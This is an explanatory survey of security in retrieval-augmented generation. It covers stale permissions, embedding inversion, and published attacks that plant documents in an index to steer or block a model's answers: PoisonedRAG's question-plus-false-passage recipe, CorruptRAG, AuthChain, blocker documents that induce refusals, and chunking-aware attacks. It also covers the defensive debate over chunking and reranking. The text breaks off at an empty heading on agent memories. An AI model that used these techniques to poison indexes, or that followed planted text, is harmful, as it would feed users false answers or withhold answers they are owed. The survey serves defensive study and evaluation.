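# Poisoned documents, adversarial metadata and stale permissions in retrieval indexes

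## How a document reaches a model's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and passes them to a language model, which then answers a question. Facebook's AI researchers introduced it in 2020, and organisations now use it to let staff and customers ask questions about manuals, contracts, wikis, support tickets and mail. The documents are kept in a retrieval index, a searchable store that holds passages of text, a numerical representation of each passage, and metadata such as the passage's title, date, source, owner and permitted readers.

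Anyone who can get a document into the index may be able to influence the model's answers. A poisoned document is one that somebody has written or altered so that the search retrieves it and it changes what the model answers. False metadata can have a similar effect, for instance when a forged date makes an old rule look current. The index also holds copies of permissions, which go stale when the originals change, so a person who lost access to a file last week may still get its contents in an answer today.

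### From the folder to the index

A human resources department might keep a salary memo in a restricted folder on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing an organisation's files. Before anyone can search the memo by meaning, an ingestion program has to copy it into the index. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes such a program, which engineers built for a customer with many sensitive files. The program fetches the memo and, separately, the list of people and groups who may open it. A SharePoint file can inherit permissions from the folder above it, but a search index has no folders, so the program works out the effective list once and records it. It identifies people and groups by fixed ID numbers because names and email addresses change.

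The program then splits the memo into chunks, passages that the index stores and retrieves separately. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chunk size is a compromise, because large chunks bury the main point and small ones break up the meaning. Chunking can cause errors even without an attacker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of an insurance assistant that wrongly confirms cover for a burst water heater, possibly because chunking split the exclusion clause.

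Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) made this practical for question answering in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They split English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words, put the article's title in front of each, and trained their models so that a question's 768 numbers would be close to those of a passage that answers it. The system can then match a question about the "bad guy" in a film to a passage about its "villain", which a keyword search would probably miss.

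Each index entry holds the chunk's text, its embedding, its metadata and an access control list (ACL), which lists the users and groups allowed to read the document. The SharePoint pipeline stores the ACL in two fields, allowedUsers and allowedGroups. Depending on the product, a missing ACL can block everyone from a document or make it public. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, a user needs to match only one of the permission fields, and an empty field admits nobody, according to Microsoft's *Indexing document access control lists (ACLs) using the push REST APIs (preview)*. Amazon Q Business, an assistant that Amazon no longer offers to new customers, treats documents indexed without any ACL as public, according to AWS's *How Amazon Q Business connector crawls Amazon RDS (Microsoft SQL Server) ACLs*.

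### From the question to the answer

When an employee types a question, the system embeds it too and scores the stored chunks against it. Karpukhin and colleagues used one encoder for questions and another for passages. With a single embedding model f, the score of document d for query q is

s(q, d) = f(q) · f(d)

The dot means the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. For vectors of length 1, the result equals the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 is a perfect match. The formula suits large collections because f(d) does not depend on the question, so the system can compute it once, at ingestion, and reuse it for every query.

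Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose an employee asks about pay and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

| Document | Who may read it | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary memo | Human resources | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00 |
| Travel policy | Everyone | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
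| Canteen menu | Everyone | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

The memo ranks first for both the head of human resources and a summer intern, because the ranking formula takes only the query and the document as inputs, not the user. A more accurate embedding model would not help, because it would retrieve the memo more reliably for everyone.

Comparing a query with millions of vectors one at a time is slow, so most large systems use approximate search. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) proposed a widely used method, HNSW, which stores vectors as points in a graph and links each point to some of its neighbours. The bottom layer contains all the points, and each layer above holds a smaller random selection of them, joined by longer links. The search starts at the top and keeps moving to the neighbour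 closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current point, it drops a layer and continues with shorter steps. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best points found so far and returns the top few. The search sometimes misses a true nearest neighbour because it can stop at points that are closer to the query than their neighbours but not the closest overall. Keeping a longer list makes this rarer but slows the search. Links depend only on distance, so the path to a public document may run through a restricted one.

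The search returns the top-k, the k chunks that score highest. With k = 2 in the example, it returns the memo and the travel policy but not the menu. Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that processes the query together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks by relevance. This is more precise than comparing two separately computed vectors, but too slow to run over the whole index. The reranker still assesses only relevance, so the memo, which is relevant, can still rank highly.

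Finally, the system pastes the text of the surviving chunks into a prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer from the prompt and from what it learned in training. The folder's permissions no longer protect the memo's text once it is in the prompt, and the model can repeat it to whoever asked. A permission check separate from the score has to keep unauthorized text out of the prompt, either by restricting the search to chunks that the user may read or by dropping the others afterwards. Both methods require reliable identification of the user, which the index may not provide. According to AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*, Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building on language models, filters results by the identity that the application passes to it but does not verify that identity.

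### What an embedding gives away

An embedding is a row of numbers that represents a text. It must preserve the text's meaning to work, so an attacker who steals only the embeddings can still learn something about the original texts. Reconstructing a text from its embedding is called embedding inversion.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker can reconstruct short texts from their embedding vectors, often exactly. The attacker has a vector and can send texts to the embedding model that produced it. A trained model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target vector, and a second trained model rewrites the guess to bring the two vectors closer. After 50 such rounds, with several candidate rewrites kept at each, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages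 exactly (a token is a word or a piece of one). From clinical notes cut to the same length, it recovered 89% of patients' full names, which were invented names inserted for research. Longer texts were harder to recover exactly. Against an OpenAI embedding model of the time, exact recovery fell from 61% at about 32 tokens to 8% at about 81, though most of the individual words were still recovered.

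Text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer commercial models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran the same kind of attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's model. The health prompts are not medical records, and they often follow stock patterns, which may have made them easier to recover. The lower rates do not show that newer embeddings are safer than those of 2023, because this attack allowed only five rounds of correction and used a narrower search.

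Attackers also need less preparation than they did. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovers the key content of a text without training a separate model for each embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a later method, Zero2Text, that needs only the ability to query the embedding model, not leaked pairs of texts and vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains inversion models that first remove the random noise added to stored vectors as a defence. Morris and colleagues found in 2023 that a small amount of noise ruined most reconstructions and reduced search quality by only about 2%, but their attacker had not adapted to the noise.

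Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that anyone who can read the vector store can effectively read the corpus. That is somewhat too strong for long chunks if it means word-for-word recovery. It still seems right to protect the memo's embedding as carefully as the memo itself, along with any copy that stays on disk after someone deletes the entry.

### Who can write to an index

The salary memo entered the index because a colleague saved it in a folder. Other routes are open to many more people. An index of web pages includes whatever their authors put there, and Amazon's documentation notes that web content has no permission model to copy. Wikis bring in content from everyone who can edit them, and shared drives bring in whatever colleagues save there, including colleagues who mean harm. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that customers can add to a company's knowledge base by filing a support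 ticket.

If an index covers email, an outsider needs only a user's address to get a document into it. Microsoft says the index behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, covers users' mailboxes. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on Copilot that began with an outsider's message to an employee and did not require the recipient to click on anything.

Some documents are written by AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions. An agent may save records of its work and search them later, so its output can become a source for later answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three research attacks that plant records in such memories, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts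 to write promotional claims into assistants' saved memories. The attempts came from 31 companies, all real businesses, which had hidden the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. How often the attempts worked varied by assistant and over time.

Researchers have studied this route more than any other. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that work mainly by inserting content before the search. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers they classified describe defences that work mainly at that stage, by controlling or tracing what enters the store.

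Planting a document in an index is different from poisoning training data, although both start with a text that someone else will collect. Training data shapes the model's parameters, the numbers that produce its answers. A poisoned training text can therefore affect the model without a search, and it can reach every product built on that model. Deleting the text afterwards does not repair the parameters. Poisoning training data can also be cheap. Darapaneni and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others in which about $60 worth of expired web domains would have let an attacker place content in very large training sets. But the attacker has to wait for someone to train a model on that content.

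A poisoned document in an index does not change the model's parameters, and, as Mu and colleagues note, the attacker needs no access to them. The document can affect answers as soon as it is indexed, but only for questions where the search retrieves it. Its influence ends when an operator removes it, unless its content remains in a cached answer or a saved memory.

The similarity score therefore does not indicate whether the user is allowed to read a chunk or whether its content is reliable. The salary memo is accurate, but most staff are not allowed to read it. Even a fully up-to-date access control list would let through a forged travel policy on a shared drive, because everyone is allowed to read it.

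## The case that a few planted documents can steer a model

A forged travel policy can affect a model's answer even in an index of millions of documents, because the model reads only the top-k chunks, often just five. An attacker who can guess what people will ask only has to make the planted text outrank the few genuine passages that compete for those places, and then get the model to prefer it to the rest. Researchers have done both in experiments since 2023, mostly with models that are now old.

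### Passages that match many questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed how easily planted text can get into search results. Their program started with a random 50-token passage and replaced one token at a time for 5,000 steps, each time choosing a replacement expected to raise the passage's average similarity to a set of training questions. The finished passages are close to gibberish. The program used the embedding model's parameters to estimate which replacements would help, so the attacker needs a copy of that model.

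A little algebra explains why one such passage can match many questions. With a single embedding model f, the average score of a passage a over n questions is

(1/n) × [f(q₁) · f(a) + … + f(qₙ) · f(a)] = m · f(a)

where m is the average of the questions' embeddings. The program is therefore looking for text whose embedding points towards the middle of the questions. Suppose two questions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A passage at (0.89, 0.45) scores about 0.89 with each of them, although it answers neither. If the questions are very different, the middle is far from all of them, so Zhong and colleagues sorted the questions into groups and built one passage for each group.

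Contriever, an embedding model trained on unlabelled text, was very vulnerable to planted passages. A single passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of test questions the attacker had not seen. These questions came from Natural Questions, a standard set with answers in Wikipedia. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 94% of questions about an unrelated collection of financial documents.

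Other search methods resisted the attack better. On the embedding model that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, a single planted passage never reached the top 20 results, and 50 passages got there for only 19% of questions. But with 500 passages, the attack succeeded for at least half the questions on every embedding model in that comparison. Passages built for one embedding model almost never worked on another, and none worked on BM25, a common keyword search method.

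This attack can fill search results with junk, but it gives little control over the answer. Zhong and colleagues put a conspiracy slogan at the start of ten passages, and at least one of them reached the top 20 for 60% of questions. Someone reading the search results would see the slogan, but a language model answering a question about something else would probably ignore it.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that aims to control the system's answer. The attacker chooses a target question and a wrong answer, for example a false name for a company's chief executive. The attacker can add a few short texts to the index for each target question, but cannot read the index, inspect the language model or query it. The attacker has the embedding model's parameters in one version of the attack, and does not know which embedding model the system uses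 in the other.

The attacker needs only modest capabilities, given how many people can add documents to an index. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

Formally, the attacker has M target questions Q₁ to Q_M, with target answers R₁ to R_M, and looks for the set of planted texts G that maximises

(1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

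D is the clean index, and D ∪ G is the index after the attack. For each question, the search picks the top-k texts from D ∪ G, and the model answers from them. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is the attacker's and 0 otherwise. The expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer.

Without seeing the index and the model, the attacker cannot directly maximise how often the model gives the target answer. Zou and colleagues instead set two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the top-k results for its question. The generation condition is that the model should give the target answer when it receives only that text. They reason that a text that produces the target answer alone is more likely to do so alongside other texts.

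The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question matches it best but contains no answer, and a passage written to support the answer may not match the question's wording as closely. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text by joining two parts, S for retrieval and I for generation.

The attacker first makes I by asking a language model for about 30 words that support the target answer, then checks whether a model that sees only this passage gives that answer. If it does not, the attacker asks for another passage. This took between one and three attempts on average. Passages by GPT-3.5 and small open models worked nearly as well as those by GPT-4.

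The attacker then needs S. If the embedding model is unknown, the attacker uses the target question as S. Any usable embedding model places a text close to itself, so the attacker need not know which one is in use, and repeating the question does not weaken the false claim that follows. If the embedding model is known, the attacker can start from the question and swap tokens, much as Zhong and colleagues did, until the embedding of the combined text, S plus I, is as close as possible to the question's. This offsets the shift caused by adding I.

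The optimisation took about 26 seconds per text and gained little. On Natural Questions, it raised the planted share of the retrieved texts from 96% to 100%, but the attack's success rate stayed at 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the success rate fell from 99% to 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the token swaps slightly damaged the meaning, and that the plain question may itself help persuade the model. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore gives almost no protection against this attack.

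### How well it worked

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on three corpora: 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts for Natural Questions, 5,233,329 Wikipedia texts for HotpotQA, and 8,841,823 web texts for MS MARCO. For each corpus, they picked 100 target questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five texts for each question and passed them to one of eight models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and several open models.

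With PaLM 2 and an unknown embedding model, the attack succeeded on 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. The lowest success rate for any of the eight models on any corpus was 88%. An answer counted as a success if it contained the target answer anywhere. The researchers also read five models' answers to the Natural Questions set, and the success rates they found were within five percentage points of those from text matching.

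Five texts planted for one question can steer a model even in a collection of 2.7 million, because each only has to outrank the fifth-best genuine passage for that question. The system retrieved five texts, and on average 4.8 of them were planted. It is not very surprising that a model repeats a claim when nearly all the retrieved text supports it. The more worrying finding is how easily an attacker can arrange this without any knowledge of the index.

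The attack also succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets when the index held 21 million Wikipedia passages. Against an agent that chose its own searches, success fell to 72% on Natural Questions and to between 50% and 60% on the other two corpora. When GPT-4 reworded the questions so that they no longer matched the phrasing the attacker expected, success was still between 79% and 93%.

An operator's routine check of overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions the attack did not target, planted texts turned up for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers, at least in the version of the attack that repeats the target question.

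### What each part contributes

Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone, again with five texts per question and PaLM 2 as the answering model. The table shows the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted and the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| Optimised near-random text | 99%, 1% | 100%, 1% | 97%, 3% |
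| The false passage alone | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| The question and an instruction to give the target answer | 73%, 62% | 99%, 93% | 75%, 71% |
| The question and the false passage | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

The first two rows show that getting a document retrieved is not enough to steer the model. On Natural Questions, a copy of the question filled every place in the retrieved results but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The near-random text, built by the method of Zhong and colleagues, succeeded no more often. The false passage without the question filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Adding the question raised the success rate to 97%.

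On HotpotQA, however, the false passage was retrieved without help, probably because HotpotQA questions name several specific people, places or works, and a passage that answers one has to mention them too. A planted text always has to be retrieved, but writing a plausible page about the right subject may be enough to achieve that. Someone who writes an inaccurate page in good faith could have the same effect. *Architecture Matters* (2026) uses plainly written false passages, produced with GPT-5.2, to represent ordinary errors in a knowledge base.

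The remaining failures fit the same explanation. In their 2024 technical report on the attack, Zou and colleagues found that genuine texts sometimes stayed in the top five results, and that the model that wrote the false passage sometimes mentioned the correct answer in it.

### One document instead of five

Planting five texts per question is a lot to ask of an attacker, and it lets the false claim win by sheer numbers. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 ordinary searches on Natural Questions and found that most returned fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, which five planted texts would easily outnumber. When PoisonedRAG was limited to one text per question, its success rate on Natural Questions fell sharply, but it still succeeded 52% to 69% of the time, depending on which of four GPT models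 gave the answer.

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 85% to 97% of the same questions with one text per question. The text still begins with the question. The rest mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as out of date, and presents the attacker's answer as current. In another version, a language model rewrites this second part as a connected passage meant to affect related questions too. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find.

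CorruptRAG exploits the preference models should have for newer sources when documents disagree. If two policies give different travel allowances, for example, the newer one is usually right. The attack succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved five, so the models apparently were not just counting how many passages supported each answer.

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AuthChain, an attack that writes a passage covering every person, place and relationship in the question, instead of copying the question itself. The passage therefore matches the question better than genuine ones that cover only part of it. AuthChain then adds a recent date and the apparent backing of a suitable institution. One such document per question reached the top five search results in 91% to 98% of cases. Averaged over six models, the attack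 succeeded on 87% of questions from HotpotQA, 82% from MS MARCO and 78% from Natural Questions.

In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues measured how much the claim of authority contributed. They gave GPT models a mixture of true and false documents for 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents. When three quarters of the documents were true, plain false documents misled GPT-4o on 2.5% of the questions. That figure rose to 46% when the researchers added the institutional backing and recent dates to the false documents. GPT-4o's resistance therefore seems to have depended more on how the false documents looked than on what it already knew.

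Rewording the questions lowered AuthChain's success rate by at most six points. The rate fell more when three rounds of related discussion came before the target question, dropping with GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the earlier discussion gave the model some evidence for the correct answer. They ran this test only on GPT-3.5, a fairly weak model.

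Single-document attacks are now a separate research field. *ToxicRAG* (2026) starts from the same two requirements, that the search returns the text and that the model adopts its claim. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five such attacks on eight models from four vendors. Its own attack names the correct answer, denies it and offers an explanation, and the denial had the most influence. No single attack was best against every model, so a test with one attack and one model can make a system look safer than it is.

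### Text that passes as genuine

A PoisonedRAG text begins by repeating the target question, which might look odd to someone reading it as a policy document. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack meant to avoid such signs. It starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for the target question. A program changes several words at once to keep the passage close to the question, while limiting its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording. A language model then adds a sentence that makes the false claim in the passage's style.

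The preparation matters because even one added sentence moves a passage's embedding. When Qian added the false claim to top-ranked passages without preparing them, only 38% stayed in the top ten, compared with 85% of prepared passages. Like the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, this method requires a copy of an embedding model. But across five search systems that Qian had not optimised for, including two commercial embedding models, an average of 65% of the texts still reached the top ten.

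Ten annotators with research experience in language processing then rated how suspicious 600 documents looked. Their combined ratings flagged 83% of the near-random passages, 57% of the PoisonedRAG texts, 15% of the SilentRetrieval texts and 7% of the genuine documents. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant, although a larger study might well confirm it.

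SilentRetrieval's success rate on Natural Questions, 57.5%, is lower than the others, but Qian used a stricter criterion. GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, so an answer that mentioned the claim and then rejected it did not count. Dahal and Xiong (2026) make the same distinction in *Prevented is Not Protected* and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

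In Qian's comparison, PoisonedRAG scored 48%, half of its original 97%. The answering model probably didn't cause the drop, because Qian used a small Llama 2 model and Zou and colleagues had also reached 97% with a Llama 2 model of that size. Most of the drop probably came from planting one document instead of five. When Qian counted every answer that contained the target, PoisonedRAG scored 64%, which is in the range that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found for one text. The stricter judge accounts for the other 16 points, from 64% to 48%. A fair estimate for one PoisonedRAG text against these older models is therefore around half of target questions, which is far below the original 97% but still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the answers.

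### Making a system refuse to answer

Some attackers only want to stop the model from answering. A restaurant owner might want an assistant to say nothing about bad reviews, or an employee might want to hide customer complaints. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming and the planted text a blocker document. A refusal is harder to catch than a false answer because it contains no claim to check, and models often decline to answer even without an attack.

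A blocker also has two parts. The first is the target question, as in PoisonedRAG, which got more than 97% of blockers into the top five. The second is a 50-token string found by trial and error. A program changes one token, sends the question again and keeps the change if the reply is closer to a refusal. The attacker does not need to know the embedding model or the language model, but has to edit the planted document and query the system repeatedly. The search averaged 160 rounds with 32 trial versions each, or about 5,000 queries per blocker, which a watchful operator might notice.

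One blocker document among four genuine passages stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before. The rate depended on the corpus, the embedding model, the type of refusal and which of six small open models generated the answer. Llama-2-7B, which one safety benchmark ranked the most trustworthy of the comparable models, was the easiest to jam. Shafran and colleagues think a model trained to be cautious about unsafe answers is also easier to push into refusing.

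Blockers, which are documents planted to stop a model from answering, are the weakest of the planted-document attacks. Those built against small models blocked answers to at most 13% of questions on larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those built directly against GPT-4o blocked one question out of ten. Rewording the question also defeated most blockers. The texts are easy to spot, with an average perplexity of 291 against 16 for genuine documents. A blocker that tells the model to ignore everything else reads more naturally and blocked answers to up to 90% of questions, but it works only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text.

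### Tests on newer models

The models in most of these experiments are several generations old. PoisonedRAG tested GPT-4, PaLM 2 and their contemporaries, and CorruptRAG tested nothing newer than GPT-4o. Even SilentRetrieval, which appeared in August 2026, used GPT-3.5 and three open models with about seven billion parameters. All of the experiments also put finished passages straight into the index, whereas a working system might split a planted document or rank it lower.

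Few published tests cover models from 2026. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports 15 attack scenarios, and its figures apply once the poisoned documents have reached the model. The attacks succeeded in 47% of scenarios with GPT-5.3, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% with Llama 4. The rates for the much older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were 47% to 53%, so GPT-5.3 was hardly more resistant. Successful attacks did not always cause harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often acknowledged the planted content without passing on its malicious instructions, and only 7% of its replies counted as safety violations. With 15 scenarios, one case changes a rate by almost seven points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, except that Llama 4 did worst. Researchers are starting to include newer models routinely. For example, the six answering models in *GuardRAG* (2026), a study of a defence, include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

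Better reasoning may not protect a model from planted documents. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes an attack in which each planted document supplies only part of a false claim, and the model infers the rest by reading them together. No single document would meet the generation condition as Zou and colleagues stated it, because none misleads the model on its own. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time across three datasets and three models. *InceptionRAG* argues that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, since the model has to connect the pieces. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and a model that reasons well might also notice that the pieces conflict with other evidence. But a system's owner cannot assume that a model with better reasoning will solve the problem.

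## The case that production pipelines stop most planted documents

The experiments so far have mostly skipped the chunking and reranking that many working systems use. Several researchers argue that these steps, which operators adopt to improve answers, not security, greatly weaken most published attacks. If they are right, laboratory success rates above 90% are a poor guide to the risk for working systems.

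### How routine processing can break an attack

Suppose an attacker adds a PoisonedRAG text to a long wiki page and a chunk boundary falls between the copied question and the false passage. The chunk with the question will rank highly but contain no answer. The chunk with the false passage will lack the words that matched the question, and it will include some of the page's harmless text, which moves its embedding further from the question's.

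Splitting a planted document between the question and the false passage should weaken the attack without ending it, because the false passages in *PoisonedRAG* often worked without the question. A split through the false claim itself would weaken the attack more.

A reranker scores chunks by how well they answer the question, so it should rank near-random text low. A fluent passage that states a false answer is harder to filter out, because it looks like a good answer and the reranker cannot check whether it is true.

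Many systems also combine embedding search with keyword search. *Semantic Chameleon* describes 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. Each attack needed two planted documents to appear in the top five results. Both appeared in 38% of attacks with embedding search alone and in none once the system added keyword scores. When the attacker optimised the documents for both kinds of search, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded, but this test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the planted documents had less competition. Keyword search would probably do little against PoisonedRAG, because its planted documents contain a copy of the question, which matches the question's keywords as well as its meaning.

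### A large drop in one study

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that attackers optimise whole documents while real systems search chunks. To measure the mismatch, they define the signal retention rate (SRR) of a planted document D for a question q:

SRR(q, D) = max s(q, c) / s(q, D)

Here c ranges over the chunks of D, so the rate is the best chunk's similarity to the question divided by the whole document's similarity. If the whole document scores 0.80 and its best chunk scores 0.24, the rate is 0.30, which means chunking has removed most of the similarity the attacker created.

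Nie and colleagues measured the rate on Natural Questions with 100 documents. At a chunk size of 128, the median was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG and 0.807 for CRCP, their own attack, designed to survive chunking and reranking. They set the survival threshold at 0.70, the level at which a reranker reliably keeps a chunk among the few it passes on. All of the PoisonedRAG documents and 7% of the CRCP documents fell below it.

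They then compared two complete systems. One searched whole documents and passed the results straight to the model, and the other added chunking and a reranker. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in the first system and then the second. Joint-GCG is an older attack that tunes a text against the search and the answering model together.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
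|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% → 13% | 88% → 17% | 85% → 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% → 32% | 94% → 35% | 90% → 36% |
| CRCP | 93% → 92% | 93% → 92% | 90% → 89% |

Five other models, from LLaMA-2-7B to DeepSeek-R1, gave similar results. The second system adds chunking and reranking at once, so these figures do not show how much each contributes. Another experiment gives some indication. CRCP's success rate fell from 92% to 56% when Nie and colleagues stopped optimising it for the reranker, and to 43% when they instead stopped optimising each chunk for coherence. They call the reranker the most important factor, but coherence mattered more in their figures.

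### Would a short text be cut at all?

PoisonedRAG's original texts have about 40 words, or roughly 240 characters, including the question placed in front. Nie and colleagues tested chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters. A PoisonedRAG text planted as its own document would fit easily in a 512-character chunk.

The main comparison probably used 512-character chunks, because CRCP's headline figure was 92%. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions and the usual way of chunking, CRCP scored 89% to 94% at 512 characters and 80% to 85% at 128. Chunks of 512 characters would have left a planted text of the original length intact, so the fall from 88% to 13% would have to come from the reranker, or from planted documents much longer than the originals. Nie and colleagues do not state how long their PoisonedRAG documents were.

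The retention rates are puzzling even at 128 characters, or about 20 words. Cutting texts into chunks that small would split most PoisonedRAG texts, but the first chunk would usually still contain the whole question. That chunk should match the question about as well as the uncut text does, which would give a rate near 1. A median of 0.319 suggests that Nie and colleagues built their documents differently, perhaps by spreading the attack over a longer text. Chunks of 20 words are also unusually small, a fifth the length of Karpukhin and colleagues' passages.

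*Architecture Matters* points out that the standard Natural Questions collection already consists of Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, so the planted texts in PoisonedRAG did compete against chunks. But the experiments did not split the attacker's own document, so the complaint that laboratory attacks ignore chunking is only partly fair. Splitting matters much less to an attacker who can file a short support ticket or create a short wiki page than to one who hides a paragraph in a long report, because a short document usually becomes a single chunk.

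### Poison inside longer documents

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case by inserting one poisoned text into a longer document, cutting the documents into chunks of 128 tokens (about 100 words), and giving the model the top three chunks. AuthChain, the best of four older attacks, succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, well below the averages its designers reported on other question sets. Some older attacks improved with larger chunks, as one would expect if the cutting had weakened them. Rewording the questions reduced the older attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%, a far larger drop than AuthChain showed in its designers' own tests.

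Reranking made little difference in this study. AuthChain succeeded on 55% of questions with a reranker and 54% without one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the chunks having little effect on the answer, which suggests that their reranker left all the chunks in the prompt. In Nie and colleagues' system, the reranker chose a smaller set, so low-scoring chunks never reached the model. An operator who relies on a reranker for protection should therefore check that it discards chunks rather than only sorting them.

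Attackers can plan for chunking and reranking. Two research groups describe attacks whose text supports the false claim wherever a system splits it, and one of these attacks, CRCP, also aims for a high reranker score. CRCP succeeded more than 70% of the time in every configuration that Nie and colleagues tested. It did worst when the system embedded the whole document before splitting it, so that each chunk's embedding also reflected the surrounding text.

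Hu and colleagues' attack, called Confundo, succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions, and on 78% with a reranker. When they trained it without accounting for chunking and rewording, its success rate fell to 59%, although the search still retrieved the planted text for 91% of questions. The search seems to have often retrieved a fragment that no longer misled the model.

These attacks take more preparation than PoisonedRAG, but not much more. CRCP needs open models similar to the target's, or access to the reranker's scores. Hu and colleagues needed no access to the target system, and their text generator has only 0.6 billion parameters. Chunking and reranking will probably stop many attackers who paste a published attack into a long document, but they are much less likely to stop someone who has practised on a similar pipeline.

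### More evidence and more searching

A working index may contain more evidence for the correct answer than a benchmark does. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added passages with the correct answer to standard collections. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. A version of CorruptRAG whose planted text describes the correct answer as outdated still succeeded 50% of the time on Natural Questions and 47% on HotpotQA. This protection depends on repetition, so it would probably help more with holiday rules that a company explains on a dozen pages than with a supplier's bank details, which might appear in only one document.

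Systems that search more than once also resist planted documents better. *Architecture Matters* compares several designs that all use GPT-5-mini, with one CorruptRAG text planted for each of 921 questions. Among the questions each system answered correctly without an attack, the attack succeeded on 82% when the system searched only once and on 44% when an agent could search repeatedly and open documents. The lowest rate was 24%, for a system that ran code over about 2,600 passages per question. That system may have compared the evidence more carefully, or the amount of genuine text may have protected it, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

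### The same dispute about agents' memories

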